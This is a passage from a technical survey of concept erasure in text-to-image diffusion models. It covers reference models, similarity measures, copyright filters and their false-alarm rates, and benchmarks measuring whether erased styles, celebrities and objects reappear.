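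The claim about combining is hardly controversial, since these models are useful because they can combine concepts. The claim that a prompt can specify the target is plausible for a character with a simple costume, but much less so for a face. "A man with blue eyes and short fair hair" fits Daniel Craig and many other people, and no description of ordinary length would specify the proportions that make him recognisable. So if a model draws Craig's face from a written description after erasure, that is better evidence of retained information than if it draws Mario from one.

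Bogen and colleagues' own demonstration is weaker than their argument. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, draws something very like Mickey Mouse when a prompt names him. But its training set includes holiday photographs from places such as Disney World, so Mickey was already in the training data. The example shows how hard it is to keep a famous character out of a training set, but not that a model can assemble one from parts.

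Ren and colleagues come closer to a test, using styles. They trained a generator on about nine million photographs after filtering out art, though about 0.7% of a sample of 10,000 still contained some, such as sculptures. They also replaced CLIP with a text encoder that had learned only from text, so that artists' names would carry no visual information. They then trained a small add-on to the model on between 9 and 50 paintings by one artist. Across 17 artists, the results scored 0.34 on an automatic measure of style similarity, against 0.22 for Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name. Because the model learned each style from paintings rather than a description, the experiment doesn't test the claim about prompts, but it does show that a model can acquire a style quickly without having learned it before.

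*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tests erased models partly by training them on a few reference images of the target. If the target returns, the model may have retained it or may have learned it from the references. Giving the same images to a model never trained on the target would help to separate the two explanations. Ren and colleagues make a comparison of this kind using StyleAligned, a method for transferring the style of a reference picture, which scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and 0.22 on the photograph-only model. Stable Diffusion was trained on art, but also on far more pictures of every kind, which may explain part of the gap.

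Bogen and colleagues doubt that the never-trained model should be called a gold standard. Besides the cost, they object that nobody can say exactly which pictures to leave out, and that two models trained on identical data may still give significantly different outputs. George and colleagues nevertheless keep it as the ideal. FADE's baseline of several random seeds partly addresses the variation between models, but it doesn't help determine which pictures to exclude.

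George and colleagues don't aim at the never-trained model directly. They look for the distribution closest to the original model's that keeps the expected amount of the target below a limit:

p(x | y) ∝ p_original(x | y) · exp(−βE(x))

E(x) measures how strongly picture x shows the target, y is the prompt and β sets the strength. Pictures of the target become rarer, and the others keep their relative frequencies. If the original model drew realistic harbours three times as often as watercolour ones, so does the new one. This goal is clear and practical, but it differs from the reference standard when a model can compose the target from other concepts. The formula makes every picture of Mario less likely, including one that a model never trained on Mario would have drawn from a good description. A developer who wants Mario out of the outputs would prefer the formula, but one who must show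 that Nintendo's pictures no longer influence the model needs the comparison with a model never trained on them.

### Does added noise show that the concept remains?

In an appendix to the preprint, Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that an erased concept can come back if the program adds enough random noise during generation. They treat generation as a path through the space of latents. Without added noise the path follows

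dx/dt = f(x, t)

where f comes from the erased model's predictions. With noise it follows

dx = f(x, t) dt + η dW

where dW is a small random push and η sets its size. The sketch assumes that in some region of the space the erased model's predictions still carry a weak trace of the target, and that the noise-free path never enters it. Random pushes make a much wider range of paths possible, by a theorem of Stroock and Varadhan, so the path now has some chance of entering the region. The trace may then grow into a picture of the target. The conclusion is that the probability of producing the target is greater than zero.

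The conclusion is correct, but it would hold for almost any model. If the added noise pushes in every direction until the end, every region with any volume has a positive probability, whatever the network predicts. Recognisable pictures of a church fill such a region, because small changes leave them recognisable. The result would also hold for a model never trained on pictures of churches, or one with random weights, so the assumption about a remaining trace isn't needed. The added noise may not be needed either. Generation starts from a random latent, and if f is well behaved, the noise-free equation has a starting point for every possible endpoint. The chance of a church was then never exactly zero, contrary to the assumption in the sketch.

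A positive probability can be extremely small. A standard Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 numbers. If each number had to fall in a range that random noise hits half the time, the chance that all of them would is about 1 in 10^4,932.

Showing only that some input makes an erased model produce the concept has a similar weakness. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, find starting latents from which erased models generate high-quality images of the erased concept. Some such latents would probably also exist for a model never trained on the concept. It is more useful to measure how often ordinary random starting latents lead to the concept, and to compare that rate with the rate in a model that never learned it.

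Only a comparison of probabilities can show whether an erased model has kept a concept. Suppose a probe makes the erased model produce a church in 30% of its pictures. If the same probe produces a church in 2% of pictures from a model never trained on churches, the erased model has almost certainly kept something. If it produces one in 28%, the probe itself is supplying most of the church. Lu and colleagues' experiments with added noise measure how often the target returns, so they are more informative than the proof sketch, but interpreting those rates properly would require comparing them with rates from a model never trained on the target.

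### Should erasing Van Gogh weaken Munch?

Training a reference model means deciding what to leave out. Lu and colleagues admit that even the ideal result is often unclear, and they ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove related styles such as Edvard Munch's.

If the target is the set of paintings by Van Gogh, an erased model mostly does not have to lose his style. A reference model trained without those paintings would still have seen every available Munch and amateur imitations of *The Starry Night*, so an erased model that still painted passable swirling skies would not have failed. Bogen and colleagues raise the same difficulty with Spider-Man, since leaving out the copyrighted pictures does not necessarily leave out pictures of people in Halloween costumes.

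If the target is instead a set of visual traits, such as swirling lines and strong contrasts of colour, the sky in *The Scream* shares some of them. Making the model worse at reproducing Munch is then part of the erasure rather than a side effect. Taken far enough, this approach becomes useless. Bogen and colleagues observe that, to be sure of losing Spider-Man, one could remove everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form.

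Lu and colleagues also ask whether erasing Van Gogh should weaken Munch but not the reverse, apparently because Van Gogh, the earlier painter, influenced Munch. But leaving Van Gogh's pictures out of a training set doesn't change Munch's, so it doesn't simulate a history in which Van Gogh never painted. A one-way effect could still arise if the training data contain many more Van Goghs than Munchs, because the model may then have learned features from Van Gogh that it also uses for Munch.

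Erasure methods and benchmarks must set a boundary around the concept being removed, whether or not their designers discuss it. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, represent concepts as a graph and choose each target's replacement by how it affects the other concepts. George and colleagues test Impressionism after erasing Van Gogh and count any loss as damage, which places Impressionism outside the Van Gogh concept.

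They also define the boundary numerically. For Pikachu, their method penalises a picture only if its average CLIP similarity to phrases such as "a photo of Pikachu" exceeds 0.22. With that threshold, the erased model still drew related concepts correctly 76% of the time. Without it, every picture counted as Pikachu to some degree, and the figure fell to 8%.

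## How resemblance is measured and turned into a filter

George and colleagues compare pictures with phrases and set a CLIP threshold of 0.22 for Pikachu. *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Teoh and colleagues, 2023) compares pictures with pictures and counts part of a generated picture as a match only above 0.85. Both limits may be sensible, because CLIP scores for a picture and a phrase are usually much lower than scores for two pictures. To interpret a similarity score, one therefore needs to know what the program compared and how unrelated pairs score.

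### Cosine similarity

Pictures can have embeddings, just as prompts do. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and a reference picture of Mario had the embedding (3, 4). A new picture at (4, 3) would score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. A picture at (5, 0) would score 0.6, and one at (4, −3) would score 0. Doubling both numbers in a picture's embedding doesn't change its score, because the formula divides by the vectors' lengths.

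In practice, unrelated pictures rarely score near 0. Zhang and colleagues marked the protected parts of real images by hand and compared them with regions of generated ones. Random regions scored about 0.58 in pictures made from random prompts and about 0.74 in pictures made from prompts designed to evoke the target. Regions that the test identified as matches scored about 0.90, partly because the test accepts only regions above 0.85. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of a match.

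### What each measure responds to

CLIP's developers trained it on captioned pictures so that the embedding of a picture lies close to that of its caption. The embedding mainly reflects what people write in captions, such as the subject of a picture, and is less sensitive to what they seldom describe, such as the exact proportions of a face.

A score for a whole picture can also miss a small match, as Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out about logos in *AMCR*. Suppose an embedding were an average over the parts of a picture. If a copied logo filled 5% of the picture and scored 0.95 against the reference, while everything else scored 0.5, the whole picture would score only 0.52. Real encoders combine the parts in more complicated ways, but small details can still get lost. Yin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues therefore use the generator's attention maps to find regions to compare.

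To measure style, a program has to ignore the subject as far as possible. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained an embedding to do this, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. They started from CLIP and collected 511,921 pictures whose captions contained style tags, such as an artist's name or a movement. Training pulled together the embeddings of pictures that shared a tag and pushed the others apart. It also pulled together altered copies of the same picture. The researchers made these copies only by flipping, rotating and resizing, which preserve style. The blurring and recolouring normally used in such methods would have taught the network to ignore texture and colour.

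In a test on WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 artworks by 1,119 artists, the picture that CSD rated most similar to a given one was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for CLIP. CLIP evidently captures a lot of information about style too, although both scores may be higher because artists often repeat their subjects.

Somepalli and colleagues also looked at pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had made in the styles of 96 artists. They suggested treating a score below 0.5 as a sign that the style is absent and a score above 0.8 as a strong sign that it is present. Pictures in the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored low, and the researchers later found a report that the model's training data had excluded his work. This gives the measure some support, but a model that had been trained on his pictures and lost only the link to his name could score just as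 low.

The cut-offs were hypotheses about comparing one generated picture with the average embedding of an artist's paintings. Later papers often treat CSD scores as if a given number meant the same for every artist. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, checked this on 1,799 works by 91 artists, using the gap

g_k = w_k − c_k

Here w_k is the median similarity between two works by artist k. To find c_k, Frochte takes the median similarity between k's works and those of each other artist, and keeps the highest of these medians. The gap was negative for 23 of the 91 artists. Two works by Delacroix typically score 0.37, while a Delacroix and a Goya typically score 0.46. A filter that compared pictures one to one with a Delacroix would therefore tend to block Goyas before other works by Delacroix.

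Many of these gaps are small, and only two of the 23 stayed clearly below zero when Frochte resampled the works. But the number of negative gaps stayed near 22, so the problem is real even if it is unclear which artists it affects. The closest rival usually belongs to a related tradition, as with the Russian landscape painters Levitan and Shishkin. CLIP and two other general-purpose embeddings show the same pattern. A correction called CSLS, which lowers the scores of pictures that lie close to many others, helps considerably. When Frochte compared each work with all of an artist's works instead of one at a time, CSLS reduced the number of negative gaps from 15 to 4.

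For a person's likeness, the usual tool is a face recogniser such as ArcFace, which appeared in 2018. The software first finds the face, crops it and aligns the eyes, nose and mouth. A network then turns the crop into an embedding. ArcFace learned from photographs labelled by person, and training gave each person a direction in the embedding space. If a photograph lies at an angle θ from the right person's direction, training replaces its similarity, cos θ, with

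cos(θ + m)

where m is a margin of about 29 degrees. A photograph 40 degrees away has a cosine of 0.77, but training treats it as if it had 0.36. The network has to move it much closer to compensate, so photographs of one person end up in a tight cluster despite differences in lighting, age or expression.

ArcFace gives no score when the face is hidden, as in a picture of Daniel Craig from behind. It was trained mostly on photographs, so its scores are probably less reliable for a caricature or an oil portrait.

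Perceptual distance measures compare two pictures location by location. The best known, LPIPS, runs both through an image-recognition network and compares the activations at matching positions in several layers. It adds up the squared differences, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which distorted picture looks closer to an original. A low distance means the pictures look alike. LPIPS suits slightly altered copies, but if Mario turns round or moves to the other side of the picture, the distance can be large although he is still recognisable. A change of style can also affect the distance even when the content stays the same, so *ArtNVG* (2024), which presents a method for restyling three-dimensional scenes, uses a different measure of content.

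Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *CopyJudge* that how well these measures work depends on the target. They assembled 60 generated pictures based on famous cartoon characters and 60 based on famous paintings, and judged half of each set to be infringing. At its best threshold, LPIPS classified 40 of the painting pictures correctly but only 34 of the cartoon pictures, four more than if it had flagged them all. SSCD, an embedding designed to recognise altered copies, got 54 of the painting pictures and 35 of the cartoon pictures right. The paintings were probably easier because an imitation of *The Starry Night* often keeps the original composition, whereas Mario can appear in any pose.

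### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can directly answer whether a picture shows Mario. If it learned about the character in training, it needs no reference picture, and it can give reasons for its answer.

Liu and colleagues' system, CopyJudge, uses several copies of the model GPT-4o to imitate a test from American copyright cases about software. One copy describes the generated picture and the protected one in terms of elements such as composition, colours and themes. Another removes elements that copyright probably doesn't protect, such as common motifs. Three more score how similar the remaining elements are, from 0 to 1. Each receives the others' scores and reasons and can revise its own, for up to five rounds, before a final copy decides. The models also receive the pictures themselves and some example pairs scored by people.

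In one case, both pictures showed a muscular figure with green skin. CopyJudge classed this as a common feature of fantasy and superhero pictures and identified a difference in clothing, with torn trousers in one and mystical dress in the other. It scored the pair 0.37. An ordinary embedding has no separate step for discounting common features such as the green skin.

CopyJudge classified 55 of the 60 cartoon pictures and 56 of the 60 paintings correctly, compared with 35 and 54 for SSCD. These results are probably optimistic, because Liu and colleagues chose the pictures by hand and apparently tuned the threshold on them. On 4,000 pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, CopyJudge was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a specialised network trained on 36,000 such pairs.

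Removing common elements helped only slightly. On 200 of the rated pairs, a single model reached 73.7% accuracy without this step and 76.5% with it. Showing the model human-scored examples instead also gave 76.5%, and the full system reached 78.5%. Results varied by one or two points between runs. The full system takes 89 seconds per picture, a long wait for a user. It wrongly gave a high score to two colourful streets that people had rated as dissimilar, and it was especially poor at recognising real people.

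### From a score to a filter

A filter needs a reference set, a similarity measure s and a threshold τ. It blocks a request or picture x if x is too similar to any reference r:

max_r s(x, r) > τ

The reference set limits what the filter can find. Zhang and colleagues collected five pictures of each target and acknowledge that generated images may contain protected features missing from those pictures. Adding references fills some of these gaps but also increases false alarms. Suppose an ordinary picture has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold for any one reference. If the chances are independent, about 9.5% of ordinary pictures will exceed it for at least one of 1,000 references.

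Checking the request takes less computation than checking the picture, because the service can act before it generates anything. In AMCR, a system that Yin and colleagues propose, a language model first splits the request into parts such as subject, clothing and colours. AMCR scores each phrase by its highest cosine similarity to any phrase on a list of risky ones. It then replaces the riskiest phrases with safer ones, balancing the reduction in risk against the change in meaning. In one example, a cheerful plumber in a red cap and blue overalls becomes a smiling technician in a neutral-coloured cap and work uniform.

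A system that scores each phrase separately can miss Mario if "red cap" is not on its list, but adding the phrase will make the system also change requests for other people in red caps.

AMCR's check on the picture compares selected regions with a protected reference picture, so someone has to choose the reference in advance. Yin and colleagues report 73.5% accuracy on what appears to be the same set of rated pairs Liu and colleagues used, and 59.3% on pictures from LAION. Companies have also started to sell checks on finished pictures. *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?* (Cheng, 2026) describes CopySight, a startup whose software scans images and video for faces, logos and other material and gives them a "Copy Score".

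### How often a block is right

He and colleagues tested two request detectors on 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary prompts. The first used a language model to judge whether a request resembled any copyrighted character. It flagged 93.68% of the character descriptions (the true positive rate) and 3.32% of the ordinary prompts (the false positive rate). The second used retrieval, comparing the request's embedding with a database of character descriptions and flagging any similarity above 0.7. Its rates were 91.26% and 4.36%. They conclude that such a detector is relatively easy to build.

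These rates come from a test in which half the requests were about protected characters. In a real service that share may be far smaller, and a larger proportion of the filter's blocks would then be mistakes. Suppose that 1 request in 200 is a true match, and that a filter catches 95% of matches and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, 500 are true matches, and the filter blocks 475 of them. It also blocks 1,990 of the 99,500 others, so only about 19% of its 2,465 blocks are correct.

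With the same share of true matches among requests, about 12% of the language-model detector's blocks would be correct, and about 9.5% of the retrieval detector's. These percentages depend heavily on that share. If 1 request in 20 were a true match, about 71% of the blocks by the filter in the example would be correct.

The measured rates are also uncertain. A false positive rate of 3.32% corresponds to about seven of the 200 ordinary prompts, so the true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be from 1.5% to 7%. The rate may be even higher in practice, because He and colleagues chose ordinary prompts that were unlikely to raise copyright problems. For example, a request for an original superhero is more likely to cause a false alarm than a request for a bowl of fruit.

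Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more true matches through. The table below gives an invented example in which the scores of matches and of ordinary requests follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, placed so that a threshold of 0.70 produces the 95% and 2% figures given earlier.

| Threshold | True matches blocked, out of 500 | Ordinary requests blocked, out of 99,500 | Share of blocks that are right |
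|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 498 | about 14,500 | 3% |
| 0.70 | 475 | 1,990 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 370 | about 110 | 77% |

Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 removes about 94% of the false alarms but raises the number of missed matches from 25 to 130. A film studio would probably prefer the lower threshold, while users who ask for a generic plumber would prefer the higher one because it is less likely to block their image by mistake.

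A service can also check both the request and the picture. Suppose each check catches 95% of matches and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, and that their errors are independent. If a flag from either check is enough to block, the two together miss only 0.25% of matches but block about 4% of ordinary requests. If blocking requires a flag from both, they catch about 90% of matches, and about 92% of the requests they block are matches, assuming 1 request in 200 is a match. Real checks probably do less well, because the same request, such as one for a plumber in a red cap, is likely to cause errors in both.

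False alarms matter less if the service changes the request instead of refusing it, because a user whose request was flagged by mistake still gets a picture, though perhaps not quite the one they wanted. He and colleagues tried this with prompts that named their 50 characters. Playground v2.5 drew about 30 of the characters from the original prompts, about 14 when the prompts were rewritten, and about 4 when the character's name and ten related keywords were also added as a negative prompt. An automatic score for whether the pictures kept the character's general traits, such as being a cartoon mouse, did not fall.

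### How far the scores agree with people

Many benchmarks also rely on automatic detectors, so a detector's errors can distort research results as well as a filter's decisions. Hoag and colleagues, most of whom work at Sony AI, tested 14 vision-language models on 14,809 images from the web and from a generator. People had checked whether each image showed a particular character, celebrity or logo. The best model was right on 67.7% of the images and had an F1 score of 71.3%. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged images that show the target, with recall R, the share of target images that the model flags:

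F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model's F1 of 71.3% is only 7.8 points above what a program would have scored by flagging every image. That program would have scored 63.5%, because 6,885 of the images showed their target. The published figures imply that the best model flagged about 86% of the images that showed the target and about 48% of those that did not.

The 48% probably overstates the problem. The labels recorded whether an image showed one particular target, but the researchers asked the models whether it showed any character, celebrity or logo. If a web search for one superhero returned a picture of another, the label would be "no" even though the right answer was "yes". Hoag and colleagues later used the same model to judge newly generated pictures, and it reported protected content for only about 8% of prompts that described a celebrity without naming them, so its false alarm rate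 on those pictures must have been far below 48%. Still, the researchers describe its model family as too prone to flag protected content, and they cite an earlier study that found the same problem in seven other models. They also suspect that the detector recognises famous targets more reliably than obscure ones.

He and colleagues compared their own judge, GPT-4V, with the majority view of six people on 200 images. Two judges can agree often by chance, so besides the 82.5% accuracy they computed Cohen's kappa:

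κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, which was about 50%. Kappa was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most pairs of human raters scored between 0.6 and 0.8 with each other, so GPT-4V agreed with people only slightly less well than they agreed among themselves. However, the six raters were all co-authors of the paper, and kappa fell to 0.52 on a second set of 50 characters. GPT-4V's accuracy on the original images also fell to 69% when the question named the character to look for, perhaps because the name biased it toward finding a resemblance.

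### Why a score is not a legal finding

A detector could agree perfectly with people about who appears in a picture and still not settle whether the picture infringes copyright. American courts decide case by case whether two works are substantially similar in their protected elements, so a picture can be recognisable and lawful. In 2024, for example, American copyright no longer covered the Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie*, who wore no gloves, but it still covered a later version with white gloves, as He and colleagues explain. A detector that correctly labels both as "Mickey Mouse" does not identify which features the law protects.

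A claimant must also show that the maker of the picture had access to the earlier work, which similarity alone does not settle, and the maker may have a defence such as fair use. CopyJudge comes closer to the legal test than the other measures because it is designed to set aside unprotected elements. But in its test on 4,000 pairs, Liu and colleagues counted a pair as infringing if people had rated its similarity at 4 or above. Those ratings measure how alike the pictures look, and no court had ruled on the pairs. For a real person's likeness, substantial similarity is usually the wrong test, since rights of publicity depend on whether people can identify the person and on how someone used the picture. A face recogniser can help with identification, but its score does not show whether the person gave permission.

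## Tests of whether the erased concept still appears in ordinary use

To test an erased model, researchers usually write prompts that name the target as an ordinary user might, without trying to trick the model. They then generate pictures and count how often a detector finds the target. If it finds Van Gogh's style in 3 pictures out of 100, most papers report an erasure score of 97%.

The score after erasure means little without the original model's score on the same prompts. To test ESD, Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 pictures of each of ten kinds of object and ran an image classifier on them. After erasure, the classifier recognised a cassette player in 0.6% of the pictures meant to show one, but the original model's rate was only 15.6%. Across all ten kinds, the rate fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. The rate for churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, apparently because ESD sometimes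 removed the crosses and left the buildings.

A score also depends on how the method was set up. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.2% for ESD on the same ten kinds of object with the same type of classifier, and 2.6% for churches. The two groups presumably used different training settings.

### Styles

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues tested the erasure of styles with 13 human participants. Participants looked at five real works by one artist and a sixth picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. The study covered four modern artists, including Kelly McKernan, and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Real works by the right artist averaged 3.85, and Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21. After ESD, pictures from prompts with the artist's name averaged 1.12. Pictures made with the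 name as a negative prompt averaged 2.22.

The study also included works by a similar human artist, which averaged 3.16, so ESD's pictures looked much less like McKernan's than a comparable painter's did. ESD's erasure is more than enough to stop an imitation from passing as McKernan's, but its pictures may not match what a model never trained on McKernan would produce. Such a model might well draw generic fantasy portraits that people would rate above ESD's 1.12.

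Surveys like this are slow, so later benchmarks mostly use classifiers, but real painting styles are hard to classify. In *UNLEARNCANVAS*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on WikiArt. It labelled 85.4% of real test paintings correctly, but only 56.7% of pictures from a version of Stable Diffusion trained on the same collection. They therefore built a dataset with styles that are easy to tell apart. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used the photo-editing service Fotor to convert them into each of 60 styles, which gives 24,000 labelled pictures. After they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on this dataset, a classifier trained for the benchmark labelled 98% of the model's pictures correctly.

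The benchmark erases one style or object at a time and reports three main scores. If the target is the Van Gogh style, they are:

- **Unlearning accuracy:** the share of pictures from Van Gogh prompts that the classifier does not label as Van Gogh.
- **In-domain retain accuracy:** the share of pictures from prompts for other styles that it labels with the right style.
- **Cross-domain retain accuracy:** the share of pictures in which it still identifies the right object, such as a dog.

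The retention scores are necessary because a model that produced only grey noise could get a nearly perfect unlearning accuracy. ESD and UCE both scored about 98% for unlearning styles, but ESD's cross-domain score was 94% and UCE's was 48%, so the classifier misidentified the object in about half of UCE's pictures. Unlearning accuracy also doesn't show what replaced the target. When Zhang and colleagues erased objects with ESD, the classifier labelled many of the results "sea" or "trees" because they contained no clear object and their textures looked like waves or foliage.

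These results may not hold for real artists, for two reasons. First, "Van Gogh" in UnlearnCanvas is one company's photo effect, which the model learned in a recent round of training on very uniform examples. Erasing it may be easier than erasing a style that Stable Diffusion learned from thousands of varied pictures on the web. Second, the erasure may not last. Zhang and colleagues erased six styles one after another, as a company might if complaints arrived over several months, and found that styles erased earlier began to reappear, which suggests that the first erasures had only suppressed them.

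### What a perfect score means

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested four methods on ten of these styles, including Cubism, Monet and Van Gogh. Two, ACE and RECELER, had an unlearning accuracy of 100% on all ten. ACE also largely preserved the model's other abilities, with retention scores of 98% within the domain and 95% across domains.

The paper used 5,000 pictures per style. If 500 of those came from prompts for the target style and the classifier found the style in none, the true rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.6%. That is strong evidence about those prompts, but the benchmark can no longer show whether ACE or RECELER suppresses styles better, or whether a new version improves on either. The result also does not carry over to other kinds of target. On prompts for nudity, a detector flagged about 12% of ACE's pictures and 17% of RECELER's.

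The reliability of a perfect score also depends on the classifier used. Komaei Koma and colleagues used CLIP to guide an added part of the training but scored the styles with UnlearnCanvas's own classifiers, so they did not train and test against the same program. A general CLIP classifier would have been less reliable. Wei and colleagues had people list the objects in generated pictures and measured how far each detector's list overlapped with theirs. CLIP's overlap was 0.97 on the original model's pictures and 0.51 on those from erased models. A specialised object classifier's overlap fell from 0.97 to 0.68. Some of the drop may come from harder prompts, because only the erased models' pictures included ones made from descriptions. Still, erased models produce odd, half-formed pictures that are rare in detectors' training data, and the 98% accuracy of UnlearnCanvas's classifier was measured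 on a model before erasure.

Whether an erased concept reappears also depends on the random starting noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran 200 nudity prompts through each erased model, first with one fixed starting noise per prompt and then with 20 others. For prompts that passed the first test, nudity returned in 7% of the new pictures for ESD, 25% for UCE and 55% for a weaker method, Forget-Me-Not. They call the apparent success of a test with one starting noise a "safety illusion".

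ESD's overall failure rate was 14% with one start and about 13% with 20, so the quicker, one-start test estimated the average well. But it cannot show that any particular prompt is safe. If a prompt produces the target 5% of the time, it will usually pass a test with one picture, but a user who generates 20 pictures has a 64% chance of getting the target at least once.

### Celebrities and characters

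For faces, several papers use a set of 200 celebrities that Lu and colleagues assembled for MACE. The method has to erase 100 of them at once and keep the other 100. The usual judge is the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which covers about 2,300 famous people. *Set You Straight* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that after MACE the detector recognised 4.3% of the erased celebrities and 84.6% of the others. Researchers combine the two rates in a harmonic mean:

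H = 2 / [1/(1 − A_e) + 1/A_k]

A_e is the recognition rate for erased people, and A_k is the rate for people the model should keep. MACE scores 0.898 on the measure that combines these rates. A model that could no longer draw anyone would score 0, because A_k would be 0. *Set You Straight* also reports that 98% of MACE's pictures contained a clear face. This check is useful because the detector would also fail to recognise a person if the face were just a smudge.

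Small differences in H between papers are not very informative. In a test on 200 celebrities, *SELECT* (2025) reports an H of 0.873 for MACE when "a person" replaces every erased name. Using a separate replacement for each celebrity, as *SELECT* proposes, raised the score of another method, SPEED, from 0.820 to 0.880 but lowered MACE's to 0.863. The two papers' scores for MACE differ by more than twice that drop.

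Erasing one celebrity at a time works at least as well as erasing a hundred at once. Wei and colleagues erased 50 people separately. When prompts included the person's name, the detector recognised that person in 89.7% of the original model's pictures, 2.7% of MACE's and 0.3% of UCE's. MACE's rate is only slightly higher when it erases a hundred people at once, although the two tests used different people.

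Pham and colleagues used a vision-language model to rate resemblance to the target from 0 to 4, and converted the ratings to percentages. A score of 25 therefore means an average rating of 1 out of 4, not that a quarter of the pictures showed the target. When they erased ten celebrities at once, ACE scored 29, the worst of five methods, despite its perfect record on styles, and UCE scored 4. When they erased Mario, the only character they tested as a target, ACE had the best score, 0.3, and UCE had the worst, 22.

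The paper's own addition, Diversified Unlearning, cut ACE's score for the ten celebrities from 29 to 14. For Mario, it helped three of the five methods, including one called AP, whose score fell from 12.7 to 8.6. But ACE's score rose slightly, to 1, and UCE's rose from 22 to 27.

### Prompts that leave out the name

The Mario scores are averages over five levels of prompt. Prompts at four levels include his name, starting with "A photo of Mario", and those at the fifth describe him without it. AP scored 38 on the fifth level. If each level supplied a fifth of the pictures, AP's average on the named prompts was only about 6. Diversified Unlearning lowered that average to about 2, but lowered the fifth-level score only to 34, so the improvement was mostly on prompts with the name. All the fifth-level pictures came from essentially one description, and other descriptions of Mario could give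 quite different results.

*RealEra* (2024) tested celebrity erasure with prompts that used famous roles and honorary titles instead of the person's name, and found MACE slightly weaker than the paper's own method.

The broadest test of this kind is Wei and colleagues' benchmark, EMMA. It covers 206 targets: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos (labelled "copyright") and 7 kinds of unsafe content. It includes no fictional characters. For each target, ChatGPT wrote five short descriptions and five longer ones that avoid the name. A dog, for example, is described as a loyal, energetic companion with a wagging tail. Each prompt is used to generate 30 pictures.

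To check the descriptions, Wei and colleagues showed four native English speakers a sample of 94 and asked them to choose the right target from five options. They were right 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones, but only 80% for styles. Some of the descriptions may still be vague, because choosing from a list is easier than identifying the target without one.

EMMA reports the share of pictures without the target. The table below reverses this and gives the percentage in which the detector found it.

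| Target | Prompt | Original model | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Name | 94.3 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| Objects | Long description | 76.8 | 38.3 | 26.2 | 29.5 |
| Celebrities | Name | 89.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Celebrities | Long description | 7.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Styles | Name | 67.8 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Styles | Long description | 10.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Logos | Name | 42.7 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
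| Logos | Long description | 15.8 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

The results are clearest for objects. MACE almost eliminates them when the prompt names them, but they still appear in 29.5% of pictures generated from long descriptions, more than a third of the original model's rate. When the prompt uses a synonym, such as "kitten" for a cat, the object appears in 9.5% of MACE's pictures, compared with 59.1% of the original model's.

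For celebrities, the low rates on descriptions are weak evidence that erasure worked. The original model drew the right person from a long description only 7.5% of the time, so it would have had an erasure score of 92.5% before anything was erased. This fits the earlier argument that a few sentences can rarely specify a face.

The results for styles and logos are harder to interpret. MACE cut the rate for named styles by about 95%, but the rate for described styles by only about 37%. For logos the cuts were 76% and 34%. The erasure clearly works less well when the prompt leaves out the name. But some of the remaining detections may be false alarms, and a model never trained on the target might produce a few matches by chance. With an original rate of only 11% or 16%, false alarms and chance matches could make up a large part of the remaining detections.

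Wei and colleagues conclude that current methods remove concepts only superficially. Their results for objects support this fairly well, because a model from which dogs or bicycles had been fully removed would probably not draw them so often from a description. The celebrity results do not settle the question. MACE's 2.7% means that the GIPHY detector seldom recognised 50 people in pictures made from prompts with their names. This is evidence of suppression for those prompts, but the figure could be just as low if the model had lost only the link between the names and the faces.

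## Experiments on damage to similar concepts

A model edited to stop drawing Barack Obama may also draw Joe Biden poorly. A guardrail should not affect neighbours such as Biden, meaning permitted concepts that resemble the erased one. Researchers measure the damage by giving the original and edited models the same prompts and comparing the pictures. The pattern of damage can also suggest what the edit changed. An edit that mainly affects names should degrade pictures of people with similar names, while one that alters what the model has learned about faces should degrade pictures of people who look alike.

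### Why overlap causes damage

The steering method of Shivam and colleagues subtracts the part of a representation that lies along a target direction. A neighbour usually has some of that part too. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, the target direction is (0.8, 0.6), and a neighbour lies at (1, 2), measured from the average of the permitted concepts. Its alignment with the target is

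(1 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.6) = 2.0

At full strength the method subtracts all of it:

(1, 2) − 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8)

The neighbour has moved by 2.0, which cuts its distance from the average by more than half, from about 2.24 to 1. This is the smallest move that removes the alignment, and it is large because the overlap is large. A neighbour at (−1.2, 1.6) has an alignment of zero and would not move.

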